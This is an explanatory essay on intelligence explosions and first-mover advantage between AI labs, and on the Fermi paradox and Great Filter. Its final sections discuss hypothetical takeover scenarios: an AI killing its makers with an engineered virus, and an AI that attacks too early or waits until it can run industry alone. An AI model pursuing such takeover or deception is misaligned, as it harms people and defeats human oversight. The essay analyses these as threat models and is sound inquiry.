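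Whether the leader can find that many depends on how much of its progress is its own. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, they are like two identical cars accelerating up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is less likely the more progress is spread over many projects. He would still expect one if a single company did about 30% of the important research at the start of an explosion lasting several years.

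The correction matters for the table above, which assumes that the lag stays at three months as growth speeds up. A leader might be 1.8 times as capable as its rival because of a fixed stock of secrets, while everything else it knows is public. If public research then speeds up until capability doubles every month, the leader stays 1.8 times as capable, but the lag falls from three months to 25 days. The leader becomes 8 times as capable as its rival only if its own secret progress speeds up as well.

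If new methods leaked slowly to rivals, the delay would help the leader more when progress is faster. If a method takes six months to reach rivals, the leader improves about threefold in that time at today's pace, or 64-fold if capability doubles every month.

### How close the race is in 2026

The leading companies are very close on public tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on it on October 28, 2026. By November 18, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months.

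Performance also becomes cheaper quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford to run a model with the same score about eleven months later. If this continued until an intelligence explosion, then within a few years many companies and governments could afford to run whatever had started it, unless someone stopped them.

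Public rankings can hide a lead, however, because they compare only the models that companies choose to show, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI used an internal model to disprove a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. If one company releases its best model at once and another waits four months, the two can look equal even though the second is about twice as far along.

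Competing AI projects are also close to one another today largely because of openness that a leader could end. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how this openness helps rivals. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computation per answer, and even that graph made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods for its model R1. A company that sells access to a model also lets rivals train their own models on its answers. These examples count against Yudkowsky's expectation that competing projects couldn't use each other's discoveries. But a company that believed an explosion had started could stop selling access and publishing results, and its rivals would then have to rely on leaks and their own research.

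A gap in computing capacity is harder to close by copying. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that the United States and its allies have a strong lead and mainly need to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. A country that learned the leader's methods but had far fewer chips could start its own intelligence explosion and still fall further behind.

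### When a head start compounds

Sytsma (2026), an economist at the research organisation RAND, built a model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* to find out when a temporary lead fades and when it grows. It follows a leading and a following economy. In the simplest version, *x* is the gap between them in the quality of their AI and *z* is the gap in how widely they use it. Once the initial head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

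d*x*/d*t* = *px* + *qz*

d*z*/d*t* = *rx* + *sz*

If *p* and *s* are negative, each gap tends to shrink by itself as the follower copies the leader. A value of −0.14 halves a gap in about five years. The number *q* measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and *r* measures how much having better AI increases its use. The lead fades if *p* + *s* is below zero and *ps* is greater than *qr*. Sytsma represents a world where AI progress has hit a wall by setting *p* and *s* to −0.25, *q* to 0.05 and *r* to 0.1. Then *ps* is 0.0625 and *qr* is 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another example, *p* and *s* are −0.2, and *q* and *r* are 0.9. Then *ps* is 0.04 and *qr* is 0.81, so the lead grows even without anything like an intelligence explosion. An explosion makes *p* positive, because better AI speeds up its own improvement, and then the lead grows even if *q* and *r*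 are zero.

Sytsma also ran 4,000 simulations of a fuller model that includes limits on hardware, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about 20% of runs, whether the head start lasted 3 months or 24. The leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 46% of runs with a 3-month head start, depending on how quickly investment could respond, and in 58% to 62% of runs with a 24-month head start. In about 96% of these cases, *p* was positive.

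These percentages depend heavily on the ranges and are not forecasts. Sytsma had no data on *q* and *r*, so the simulations draw both evenly from 0 to 1. If *p* and *s* are −0.2, *qr* is greater than *ps* in about five out of six draws, so most leads were bound to grow. The effect of the head start's length is more informative. A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed whether there was a gap, which suggests that a lead of a few months could be enough to produce one if AI strongly accelerates its own progress.

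Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest is more cautious. If larger economies grow faster, the largest pulls ahead, but countries that trade with each other can act as one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To pull ahead of them all, it would first need more than half of world output. That is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would give the United States about 70%.

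The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping people abroad use those factories and workers. An AI might teach a German manufacturer to make advanced robots, and the robots and much of the knowledge would then be in Germany. Forethought thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

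### Could the leader stop its rivals?

Even with an economy 100 times as large, the leader would still have to make its rivals stop to prevent a second explosion, and some of them have nuclear weapons. According to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee that human-level AI might give the first country to build it a sudden "decisive wonder weapon". The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any such weapon could overcome nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AI will not enable a country to destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or to block every missile that survives. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably,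 disconnect them from networks and find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, a country with a huge lead still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival to shut down its data centres.

Fearon's argument applies most strongly to open attack. A leader might instead sabotage a rival's computers, pay the rival to stop, or negotiate a treaty. Kokotajlo imagines a company that gains control of the US government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism designed with AI's help. Deterrence offers little protection against such methods because a government may not know who is responsible, or even that anything has happened.

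Rivals may also act before the leader has finished. In the same collection, the defence analyst Karl Mueller argues that a country might attack because it fears, even mistakenly, that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race based on the expectation of such an advantage is itself a serious danger. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, which would make an attack less tempting. If other countries did the same, it would also be harder for any leader to remain the only one.

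At the pace METR measured, a hundredfold advantage requires a lead of about two years, and no company is known to have one. If progress stayed near that pace, a second explosion would probably follow the first within months, and others later as costs fell. For the first to be the only one, either progress would have to become several times faster while the leader kept most of its discoveries secret, or the leader would have to stop its rivals without overwhelming strength.

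## What does the silent sky say about earlier intelligence explosions?

Civilisations around different stars could easily be billions of years apart, whereas competing AI laboratories may be only months apart. Rocky planets in the Milky Way are about 7 billion years old on average, and the Earth is 4.5 billion. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) estimates that if technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, other civilisations should have an average head start of about 2.5 billion years. If one of them had an intelligence explosion that long ago, whatever came out of it has had ample time to reach us.

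### Why is nobody here?

The astronomer Michael Hart turned this thought into an argument in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He began with what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. If there were other intelligent beings in the galaxy, he reasoned, some would have spread through it and settled here. Since none have, he concluded that they probably don't exist.

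Hart first had to show that the journey is possible. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to about 0.5% of *Mc*², where *M* is its mass. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the fuel's *mc*², and Hart assumed that an engine could use a third of that. The ship then needs 2.1 times its own weight in fuel to reach full speed. It needs the same amount to stop, and must accelerate that fuel too, so it sets out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. A trip to Sirius would take 88 years, which is long for a human crew but not obviously too long for robots or for a ship where several generations live and die.

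He then imagined that people settle the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and that each colony sends out expeditions of its own. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. Later authors have used other speeds:

| How the travellers move | Time to spread through the galaxy |
|---|---|
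| A tenth of the speed of light, no pauses | 650,000 years |
| A tenth of the speed of light, with time to build at each stop | about 2 million years |
| A hundredth of the speed of light | about 20 million years |
| Self-replicating probes with rockets like those of 1980 | under 300 million years |
| The speed of the Voyager spacecraft | under 2 billion years |

The second and third rows come from Bostrom's *Where Are They?* (2008), and the last two from Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Even the longest time is a fraction of the galaxy's age of roughly 10 billion years.

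Hart thought it would be too great a coincidence if others were on their way but not here yet. He divided the galaxy's history into 5,000 periods of 2 million years. For others to still be travelling, the first starfaring species must have taken about 5,000 periods to appear, and we must have followed less than one period later.

Hart was also unconvinced by explanations based on motive, because they have to hold for every civilisation at every time after it becomes able to travel. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega preferred contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, they could have changed their minds by 599,000 BC, and their preference would not explain why nobody came from Procyon or Altair. He concluded that we are probably "the first civilization in our Galaxy" and that a long search for radio messages would probably be a waste of money.

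Tipler (1980) strengthened the argument by replacing Hart's settlers with self-replicating probes. He assumed that a species able to communicate between the stars would eventually build a machine with human-level intelligence that could construct anything, including copies of itself. If the builders wanted to make contact, a probe could put a sign a thousand miles wide in orbit around an inhabited planet. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) gives a modern version of the calculation, in which the probes fill the galaxy in 24 generations and about a million years.

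Tipler's probe is already a rather capable AI, so the argument applies at least as well to civilisations that have had an intelligence explosion as to those that have not.

### Sagan and Newman's reply

In 1983, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They called his approach solipsist because it implies that we are the only technological civilisation in the galaxy, which conflicts with the Copernican principle that our place in the universe is not special.

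Sagan and Newman mainly argued that nobody sensible would build the probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* explains that they compared the probes to viruses. Machines that keep multiplying would eventually consume a huge share of the galaxy's raw material and endanger everyone, including their makers. A civilisation that understood this would never launch one, so the absence of probes would not be evidence that there are no civilisations.

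Newman and Sagan had also questioned the speed of expansion. In their 1981 model, which Drake (1985) compares to the diffusion of a gas, colonies spread outward only as their populations grew, and the frontier moved far more slowly than the ships. But the slower pace matters less than it seems to. Tipler pointed out in a letter printed in The New York Review of Books that, by Sagan's calculations as well as his own, a civilisation would need less than a billion years to fill the galaxy.

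The argument from danger is weaker than it looks because, like the arguments Hart had already rejected, it must hold for every civilisation, including reckless ones. Sagan and Newman thought it would, since aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with nuclear weapons and only those that no longer wanted territory would survive. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, objected that they gave no reason to expect this to happen so reliably. Ellery answers the worry that probes might mutate by noting that error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfect and that filling the galaxy takes few generations. But error correction would also preserve any dangerous flaw in the original design. That risk might well deter a careful civilisation, but a single careless one would be enough to fill the galaxy.

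Biologists were less sure of the Copernican principle than astronomers were. Tipler noted that believers in alien intelligence were mostly astronomers and physicists, while leading experts on evolution tended to think human intelligence was unique in the galaxy. Centauri Dreams quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who suggested in 1972 that scientists had overreacted to the old belief that the universe was made for us. Ellery even uses the principle to support Tipler's argument. People are now working on self-replicating machines, so if we are typical, other technological species would have built them too, and their probes should be here.

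### The Great Filter

Hart and Tipler wrote mainly about one galaxy. Hanson extended the argument to everything we can see, and asked what had gone wrong everywhere else. He listed the steps from dead matter to visible expansion:

1. The right kind of star system
2. Something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
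6. Multicellular life
7. Animals with large brains that use tools
8. Where we are now
9. An explosive expansion through space

If *p*₁ is the chance that a star passes the first step, *p*₂ the chance that it passes the second after passing the first, and so on, then the chance that it passes all nine is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₉. The visible universe has about 10²² stars, and as far as anyone can tell, none of them has produced an expansion that reached us. The product therefore can't be much more than 10⁻²², and the Great Filter is whatever makes it that small.

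This does not require any single step to be nearly impossible. In a more detailed version, Hanson counts about nine difficult biological steps and adds two more, for getting the right planet and for surviving long enough to expand. If the chance of passing each of these eleven steps is 1%, multiplying the chances gives 0.01¹¹, or 10⁻²².

We have passed ten of the eleven steps. Suppose biologists discover that four of those ten are almost certain to succeed on any suitable planet. The sky would be as silent as before, so the other seven steps would have to account for the whole filter, and the average chance of passing each one would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,400. If all ten turned out to be easy, the chance of passing the last would have to be 1 in 10²². Evidence that the earlier steps were easy therefore lowers our estimated chance of passing the last one.

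This is why Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. If life had begun there independently, it would probably have begun on millions of planets in the galaxy, and the filter would have to come later. Fossils of bacteria would be bad news, and the skeleton of a small mammal would be very bad news. But rocks thrown up by impacts might have carried microbes between Mars and Earth, in which case, as Hanson notes, we would learn little about how hard it is for life to begin.

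Bostrom says a good candidate for one of the hardest steps in our past happened only once, and long after everything it needed was in place. Flight and sight don't qualify because they evolved several times. The complex cell, which has a nucleus and makes up all animals and plants, meets both criteria. As far as Bostrom knows, it evolved only once, 1.8 billion years after the first simple cells.

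A filter ahead of us would have to stop nearly every civilisation permanently. A collapse followed by recovery a thousand years later would be too short a delay to matter, and asteroid impacts would miss some civilisations by luck. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of them. AI is an obvious candidate, although an AI that destroyed its makers might go on to expand into space itself.

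Even if the filter lies ahead of us, it need not be a catastrophe, because the last step could be hard without killing anyone. Hanson allows that interstellar travel may be effectively impossible, even for intelligent machines. We would then have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the Solar System, even slowly.

### From a silent galaxy to a number

A silent sky limits how large each planet's chance of producing a visible expansion can be. If *N* planets each have the same independent chance *p* of producing one, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. We can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* large enough to make this less than 5%. For large *N*, the cut-off for *p* is very close to 3/*N*.

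*Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) applies this reasoning to a telescope search for life on about 60 planets. If the search finds nothing, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of such planets have detectable life. By the same formula, if the Milky Way has 10 billion planets that are suitable and old enough, and none has produced a visible expansion, then with the same confidence *p* is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in three billion. If *p* were ten times as large, we would expect 30 expansions, and the probability of seeing none would be about one in ten trillion.

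The calculation assumes that we would have noticed any expansion. If we would have noticed only a fraction *v* of expansions, the limit rises to 3/(*Nv*). With *v* at one in a thousand, the Milky Way could have had about 3,000 expanding civilisations. With *v* at zero, there is no limit. Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention models in which settlers spread across the galaxy but leave some planets untouched, possibly including ours. Crawford warns that searches have covered far too little for us to treat the lack of evidence as evidence that nobody is there. We can be fairly confident that nobody took over the Earth, because that would have cut short the evolution that led to us, but much less confident that there is no small probe in the asteroid belt.

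The planets also have to be independent of each other. If one early civilisation had spread quietly and stopped all others from doing anything visible, the silence of the other planets would have a single cause, and we couldn't count them as billions of separate trials.

### Few explosions, or quiet ones

An intelligence explosion need not lead to an expansion. Suppose there have been *M* earlier explosions in our galaxy, and each had an independent chance *q* of leading to an expansion we would have noticed by now. The chance that we would have noticed no expansions is (1 − *q*)ᴹ. The table shows how large *M* can be before this chance drops below 5%.

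| Chance that an explosion leads to visible expansion | Most earlier explosions that fit the silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

This calculation does not include the number of planets, so we can use it without knowing how common life is, and its only uncertain input is *q*.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil in effect takes *q* to be close to 1. He argues in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a civilisation needs only a few centuries after its first computers to remake its surroundings on a vast scale and spread outward at close to the speed of light. A civilisation ahead of us would probably be ahead by much more than a few centuries, so its works should be obvious. We see none, so he concludes that we are probably in the lead.

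If *q* is that high, the inference is a good one, and there are some reasons to think it is. Bostrom points out that most resources are in space, and that almost any goal, from supporting a larger population to building giant temples or supercomputers, takes resources. A civilisation that stays at home for 50,000 years and then decides to expand has hardly been delayed. The alternative is also demanding. The table shows that if there have been a thousand explosions, about 99.7% of them must stay quiet, and even 99% is not enough. This puts a number on Hart's objection to explanations from motive.

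But the thousand cases may not be independent. Perhaps no one can travel between the stars, for instance because the debris there is lethal. Drake discusses this possibility, although studies of meteors don't support it. Hanson considers whether advanced life might live mainly on dark matter and ignore the stars, or whether the best way to use a star might leave it looking natural. If something like this is true, *q* is nearly zero in every case, and a thousand silent explosions are no more surprising than one.

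This limits the strength of Kurzweil's argument. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the galaxy has had thousands of explosions or none, and gives a 10% chance to some universal reason why explosions stay invisible. A silent sky is then certain if there have been no explosions and has a 10% chance if there have been thousands, so after seeing one, this person should lower the chance of thousands from 50% to about 9%. More searches that find nothing won't lower it much further. That would take evidence about what superintelligent machines can do and what goals they would have.

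AI may also change the motives we should expect. Hanson predicts expansion because in a competitive society somebody will always want the unused resources, whatever the majority prefers. He makes an exception for societies that no longer compete internally. A singleton would be such a society, and it might keep to one policy for millions of years, which also weakens Hart's point that cultures change. But the hypothesis requires every singleton to choose to stay at home, because one with a different goal would fill the galaxy. Nobody has given a convincing reason why they should all choose alike.

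Civilisations might also be hiding from us, an idea known as the zoo hypothesis. Crawford considers this the most plausible way to reconcile many civilisations with the silence, and thinks the choice may be "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological civilisations have been very rare. But he sees no reason why several independent civilisations should all follow the same rules about staying hidden. He therefore leans towards rarity, with the probable cause being that one or more of the biological steps is very unlikely. The argument does not show which steps are unlikely, or how unlikely they are.

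### How surprising is an empty galaxy?

Perhaps the silence only seems strange because people expected too many civilisations. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions (such as the share of planets where life begins) and by the average time a civilisation lasts. They typically use a single best guess for each factor. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this can give badly wrong estimates.

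Their toy example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying these guesses gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy would seem deeply mysterious.

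If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the nine results, and repeat this many times, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is high because in a few draws most of the factors are large, which gives thousands of civilisations. In half of the draws, the expected number is below about 9. Multiplying best guesses gives the right average but doesn't show how often the galaxy is empty.

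The real factors are much less certain than this. Estimates of how often life begins on an Earth-like planet differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges meant to reflect current scientific knowledge, then took into account that we have seen no other civilisations. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. The higher figures come from treating the silence as stronger evidence, for example by assuming that civilisations would have spread.

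These percentages depend on how low the ranges go, and nobody has measured how rarely life begins. If chemists found an easy route from simple molecules to cells, the probability that we are alone would fall considerably. Even so, our ignorance about biology is enough to make an empty sky unsurprising, so the silence is no special reason to expect disaster ahead. No intelligence explosion can have happened elsewhere if no one else has ever built a computer.

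### What the timing of evolution can tell us

The history of life on Earth might show how lucky we have been. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter introduced the hard-step reasoning that Shulman and Bostrom later applied to human evolution.

Carter started from the coincidence that intelligence took more than 4 billion years to evolve on Earth and the Sun's useful lifetime is of the same order. As far as we know, evolution and the burning of stars are unrelated, so there is no reason for them to take similar amounts of time. If evolution usually produced intelligence much faster than stars age, we should have expected to find ourselves near the start of the Earth's habitable period. If it is usually far slower, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must have produced it before their star's useful lifetime ended, often quite late. Carter thought the second case fits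 us better.

Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In the successful attempts, the two easiest locks take about their usual time, 0.0096 and 0.075 hours. The third takes 0.20 hours, and the last two take 0.24 hours each, even though the fifth is ten times as hard as the fourth. About 0.24 hours remain at the end.

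The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose that hard step *i* has a small, constant chance *λᵢ* per unit of time of happening once the previous steps are complete. The probability that all *n* steps are complete by time *T* is then approximately

*P* = *λ*₁*λ*₂…*λₙ* × *T*ⁿ / *n*!

The chance that a planet produces intelligence grows as the *n*th power of the time available, where *n* is the number of hard steps. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely to produce intelligence. Of the planets that produce it within their habitable period, only about 3% do so in the first half. Civilisations with a very long head start on us should therefore be rarer than the average age of planets suggests.

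The formula also gives an estimate of *n*, because the time left at the end averages *T*/(*n* + 1) in the successful cases. If the Earth has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and has about 1 billion left, then *T* is 5.5 billion years and *n* is about 4.5. According to Haqq-Misra and colleagues, published estimates are usually between four and six.

We can use the model to count the hard steps, but it gives us almost no information about how rare we are. In the successful attempts, a lock that usually takes 10 hours to open takes the same time as one that usually takes 100. Likewise, the dates of our fossils look the same whether a step usually takes 30 billion years or 30 trillion, so we can't use them to work out the size of the filter.

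Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright dispute that there were any hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), they argue that life evolved roughly when the environment allowed it to. The early Earth's air contained too little oxygen for people or for some of our necessary ancestors. As the oceans and atmosphere changed, new forms of life became possible one after another. Each may then have evolved fairly predictably, in which case the long delays would reflect slow geological change.

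The other main evidence for hard steps is that some transitions seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations for this. A transition may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. Or the first organisms to make it may have taken over the available niche and shut out later arrivals, much as a first mover in AI might do to its rivals.

Hanson had noticed part of this problem in 1998. Large complex cells appear in the fossil record at about the time oxygen built up in the air, after the iron in the oceans had rusted, so a lack of oxygen may have delayed them. He suggested that hard steps could have happened earlier, in populations too small to leave fossils. Both accounts fit the record, and Mills and colleagues propose to test theirs by growing simple and multicellular organisms under conditions like those of the early Earth, and by looking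 for oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets.

If they are right, the silence becomes harder to explain. Planets with a geological history like ours would often produce intelligence, so either such planets would have to be extremely rare for some other reason, or the filter would lie between our present stage and visible expansion. Many intelligence explosions without visible traces would then be a more serious possibility than Carter's reasoning suggests.

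### Nearly empty or nearly full

Many people who search for alien signals hope for something in the middle, a galaxy with enough civilisations to find but not so many that we would have noticed them already. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2025), the astronomers David Kipping and Geraint Lewis argue that this middle is an unlikely place to be. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.)

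They treat the galaxy like a garden with a limited number of plots. Civilisations are born on empty plots and eventually die, and after a while births and deaths balance. If *R* is the ratio of the birth rate to the death rate, the share of plots in use settles at

*F* = *R* / (1 + *R*)

When *R* is 0.001, about 0.1% of the plots are in use, and when *R* is 1,000, about 99.9% are. The share is moderate only if births and deaths happen to be nearly equal.

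We do not know *R*, even roughly. Suppose it could be anything from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, with each power of ten equally likely. The galaxy is between 1% and 99% full only if *R* is between about 1/99 and 99, which covers four of the twenty powers of ten. So there is a 20% chance that the galaxy is in that range, a 40% chance that it is less than 1% full, and a 40% chance that it is more than 99% full. Kipping and Lewis think that observations rule out a crowded galaxy, which leaves a nearly empty one as the most likely case.

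The result depends on giving each power of ten the same weight, which is a common way to express complete ignorance but is still a choice. A "nearly empty" galaxy could also contain many civilisations. If it has 10 billion suitable planets and one in a million has a civilisation, 10,000 civilisations exist now.

Intelligence explosions would make a partly filled galaxy even less likely. If the resulting machines can repair and copy themselves, they may almost never die out, and if they settle new planets, each civilisation starts others. Both effects raise *R*, and a single early explosion like this could have taken the galaxy from nearly empty to nearly full within a few million years.

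## Could AI itself be what stops civilisations from expanding?

Machines that can repair and copy themselves might almost never die out, but they might also destroy the civilisation that built them. Some writers therefore suspect that AI is the Great Filter, killing the civilisations that build it and leaving nobody to cross space. Whether this explains why we see no sign of other civilisations depends on what the AI does afterwards.

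| | The AI expands | The AI does not expand |
|---|---|---|
| The makers survive | Visible | Silent, if the makers stay at home too |
| The makers die | Visible | Silent |

What happens to an AI's makers has almost no effect on what astronomers see. We would notice machines taking apart the planets of a distant star whether or not they had killed their makers. An AI disaster therefore explains the silence only if it leaves behind nothing that expands. A harmless AI would explain it equally well, as long as neither it nor its makers ever left home. The table is based on the assumption that expansion is visible, which some authors dispute.

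### A lifetime of 200 years

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) argues that technical civilisations typically last less than 200 years because they develop superintelligent AI before they can live on more than one planet. The danger starts before AI becomes superintelligent, when rival groups turn AI into weapons, machines make military decisions faster than anyone can follow, and a conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys people and AI alike. If a civilisation survives this stage, a superintelligent AI may kill its makers, for instance with an engineered virus, because it sees them as a nuisance that uses up energy and space.

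A civilisation with settlements on several planets would be safer, because a disaster on one could spare the others, which could then learn from it. (This may be optimistic, because a superintelligence that could wipe out one planet could probably reach the next.) But Garrett expects AI to arrive first, because progress in AI depends mainly on data and computing power, whereas spaceflight is limited by energy and materials. Humans might be a few decades from superintelligence, but many decades or even centuries from a self-sustaining settlement on another planet. The estimate of 100 to 200 years depends on disaster coming before settlement, and on every other civilisation developing the two technologies in the same order. The only evidence for that order is our own history so far.

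Garrett puts this lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation. In an optimistic version, the galaxy produces 0.1 suitable planets a year, and a tenth of them eventually have a civilisation that uses radio. The number of such civilisations at any one time is then

*N* ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01*L*

If *L* is 100 to 200 years, *N* is one or two. Radio telescopes observe small patches of sky, so they would almost certainly miss so few civilisations. Biologists often suggest fractions many orders of magnitude smaller than a tenth, which would make the galaxy silent even if AI had no effect.

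On the optimistic numbers, a new civilisation also appears every century. If that rate had held for the past 5 billion years, there would have been 50 million civilisations, and nearly all of them must have failed. *L* is an average, so a few survivors can dominate it. If one civilisation in a million escaped and lasted a billion years, the average would rise by 1,000 years and about ten more civilisations would exist at any time. Visible expansion must be rarer still. If none of the 50 million civilisations expanded visibly, the reasoning applied earlier to silent planets would put the chance that a civilisation does so below about one in 17 million, with 95% confidence.

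*L* counts only the years in which a civilisation is detectable by radio, so a short *L* need not mean an early death either. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that accelerating technology shortens the period in which astronomers could detect a civilisation. One that changed its technology after two centuries would no longer be counted in *N*, even if it were still thriving.

### What happened to the machines?

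Garrett also writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel, and could spread through the galaxy even if the journeys were very long. This is a problem for the virus scenario. People may need centuries to settle another planet, but an AI that has killed them doesn't need air, food or a place to raise children. The nuclear war scenario does explain why no machines survive, because the war destroys them along with their makers.

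*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the general objection that an AI which kills its makers and spreads is itself the kind of expanding life the filter is supposed to prevent. ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI, whose goals conflict with human welfare.) The idea came from Hanson's aside that the disaster ahead of us can't be an unfriendly super-AI "because that should be visible".

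If anything, AI makes the lack of any sign of alien civilisations more puzzling. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* points out that we now have to explain the absence of the machines as well as of their makers, and that it is easier to imagine machines settling the galaxy quickly.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) uses simulations based on the Drake equation, which suggest that AI would be the main form of intelligence in the Milky Way in most cases, and in the universe in virtually all. To explain the silence, the paper proposes that such an AI would consider us neither a threat nor a resource, and would either ignore us or study us. That might explain why nobody has contacted us, but not why we see no machines, since the paper also assumes that they would be practically everywhere and make no effort to hide.

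Anyone who accepts the 2012 objection has to choose between worrying about a spreading AI and worrying about something else that stops civilisations like ours. If a million civilisations in our galaxy have reached our stage, the fact that we see no expansion means that the chance of such a civilisation ending with a visibly spreading AI is very probably below three in a million. Something else stopped the others, and it is a much greater danger to us than a spreading AI. If instead nine in ten civilisations at our stage end with a spreading AI, then probably no more than one reached our stage before us, and most of the filter is behind us.

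*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that the first possibility is reassuring. Unless we are unique, something must stop civilisations from growing by another five to seven orders of magnitude. That could be self-destruction, but not an AI that consumed resources without limit, because we would see it. This argument depends entirely on there having been others like us. If life almost never begins, there were no earlier AIs to look for, and seeing none is no evidence of how dangerous ours will be. The 2012 post allows for this, suggesting that perhaps only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ produces intelligent life, which then has one chance in ten of getting safely through an intelligence explosion.

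### If AI is easy

In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that either the filter is early or AI is hard. An advanced AI could easily colonise the universe, so whatever keeps the universe empty must stop civilisations before they build one. If building one is easy, we have almost done it, and little of the filter can lie ahead of us. If it is hard, most of the filter could still lie ahead, and the difficulty of AI could be part of it.

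If the difficulty of building AI is a filter ahead of us, it must stop nearly every civilisation for good, not just slow it down. It was easier to believe in 2014 that AI was that hard to build. AI now does a large share of the work of improving AI, which leaves fewer steps that could be that hard. This favours an early filter, although some step between today's systems and a machine that can run an industry in space may be far harder than it looks.

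The dilemma is incomplete, because civilisations might usually die just before they build such an AI. But different civilisations probably invent things in different orders. If 99% of them discovered some fatal weapon first and 1% discovered AI first, half a million out of 50 million civilisations would still get their AI. Weapons that use AI partly avoid this problem, because a civilisation will normally build weaker AI before superintelligent AI. It therefore has to live through a period when its machines can fight a war but can't yet survive without people. Garrett's nuclear war would happen in this period.

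A failed takeover could have the same result. An AI might be able to release a lethal virus before it can run mines, power stations and chip factories by itself. If it attacked then, the electricity would fail soon after people died out, and nothing would be left that could expand. A more capable AI would foresee this and wait, so this explanation works only if the AI is both very dangerous and badly mistaken.

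Such disasters must also be permanent. If a few thousand people survived and their descendants took 100,000 years to rebuild, the civilisation would get another try. With a 10% chance of success each time, it would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries, which would take about 2 million years. Extinction would prevent this, but the war or virus would have to kill everyone on nearly every planet where it happened.

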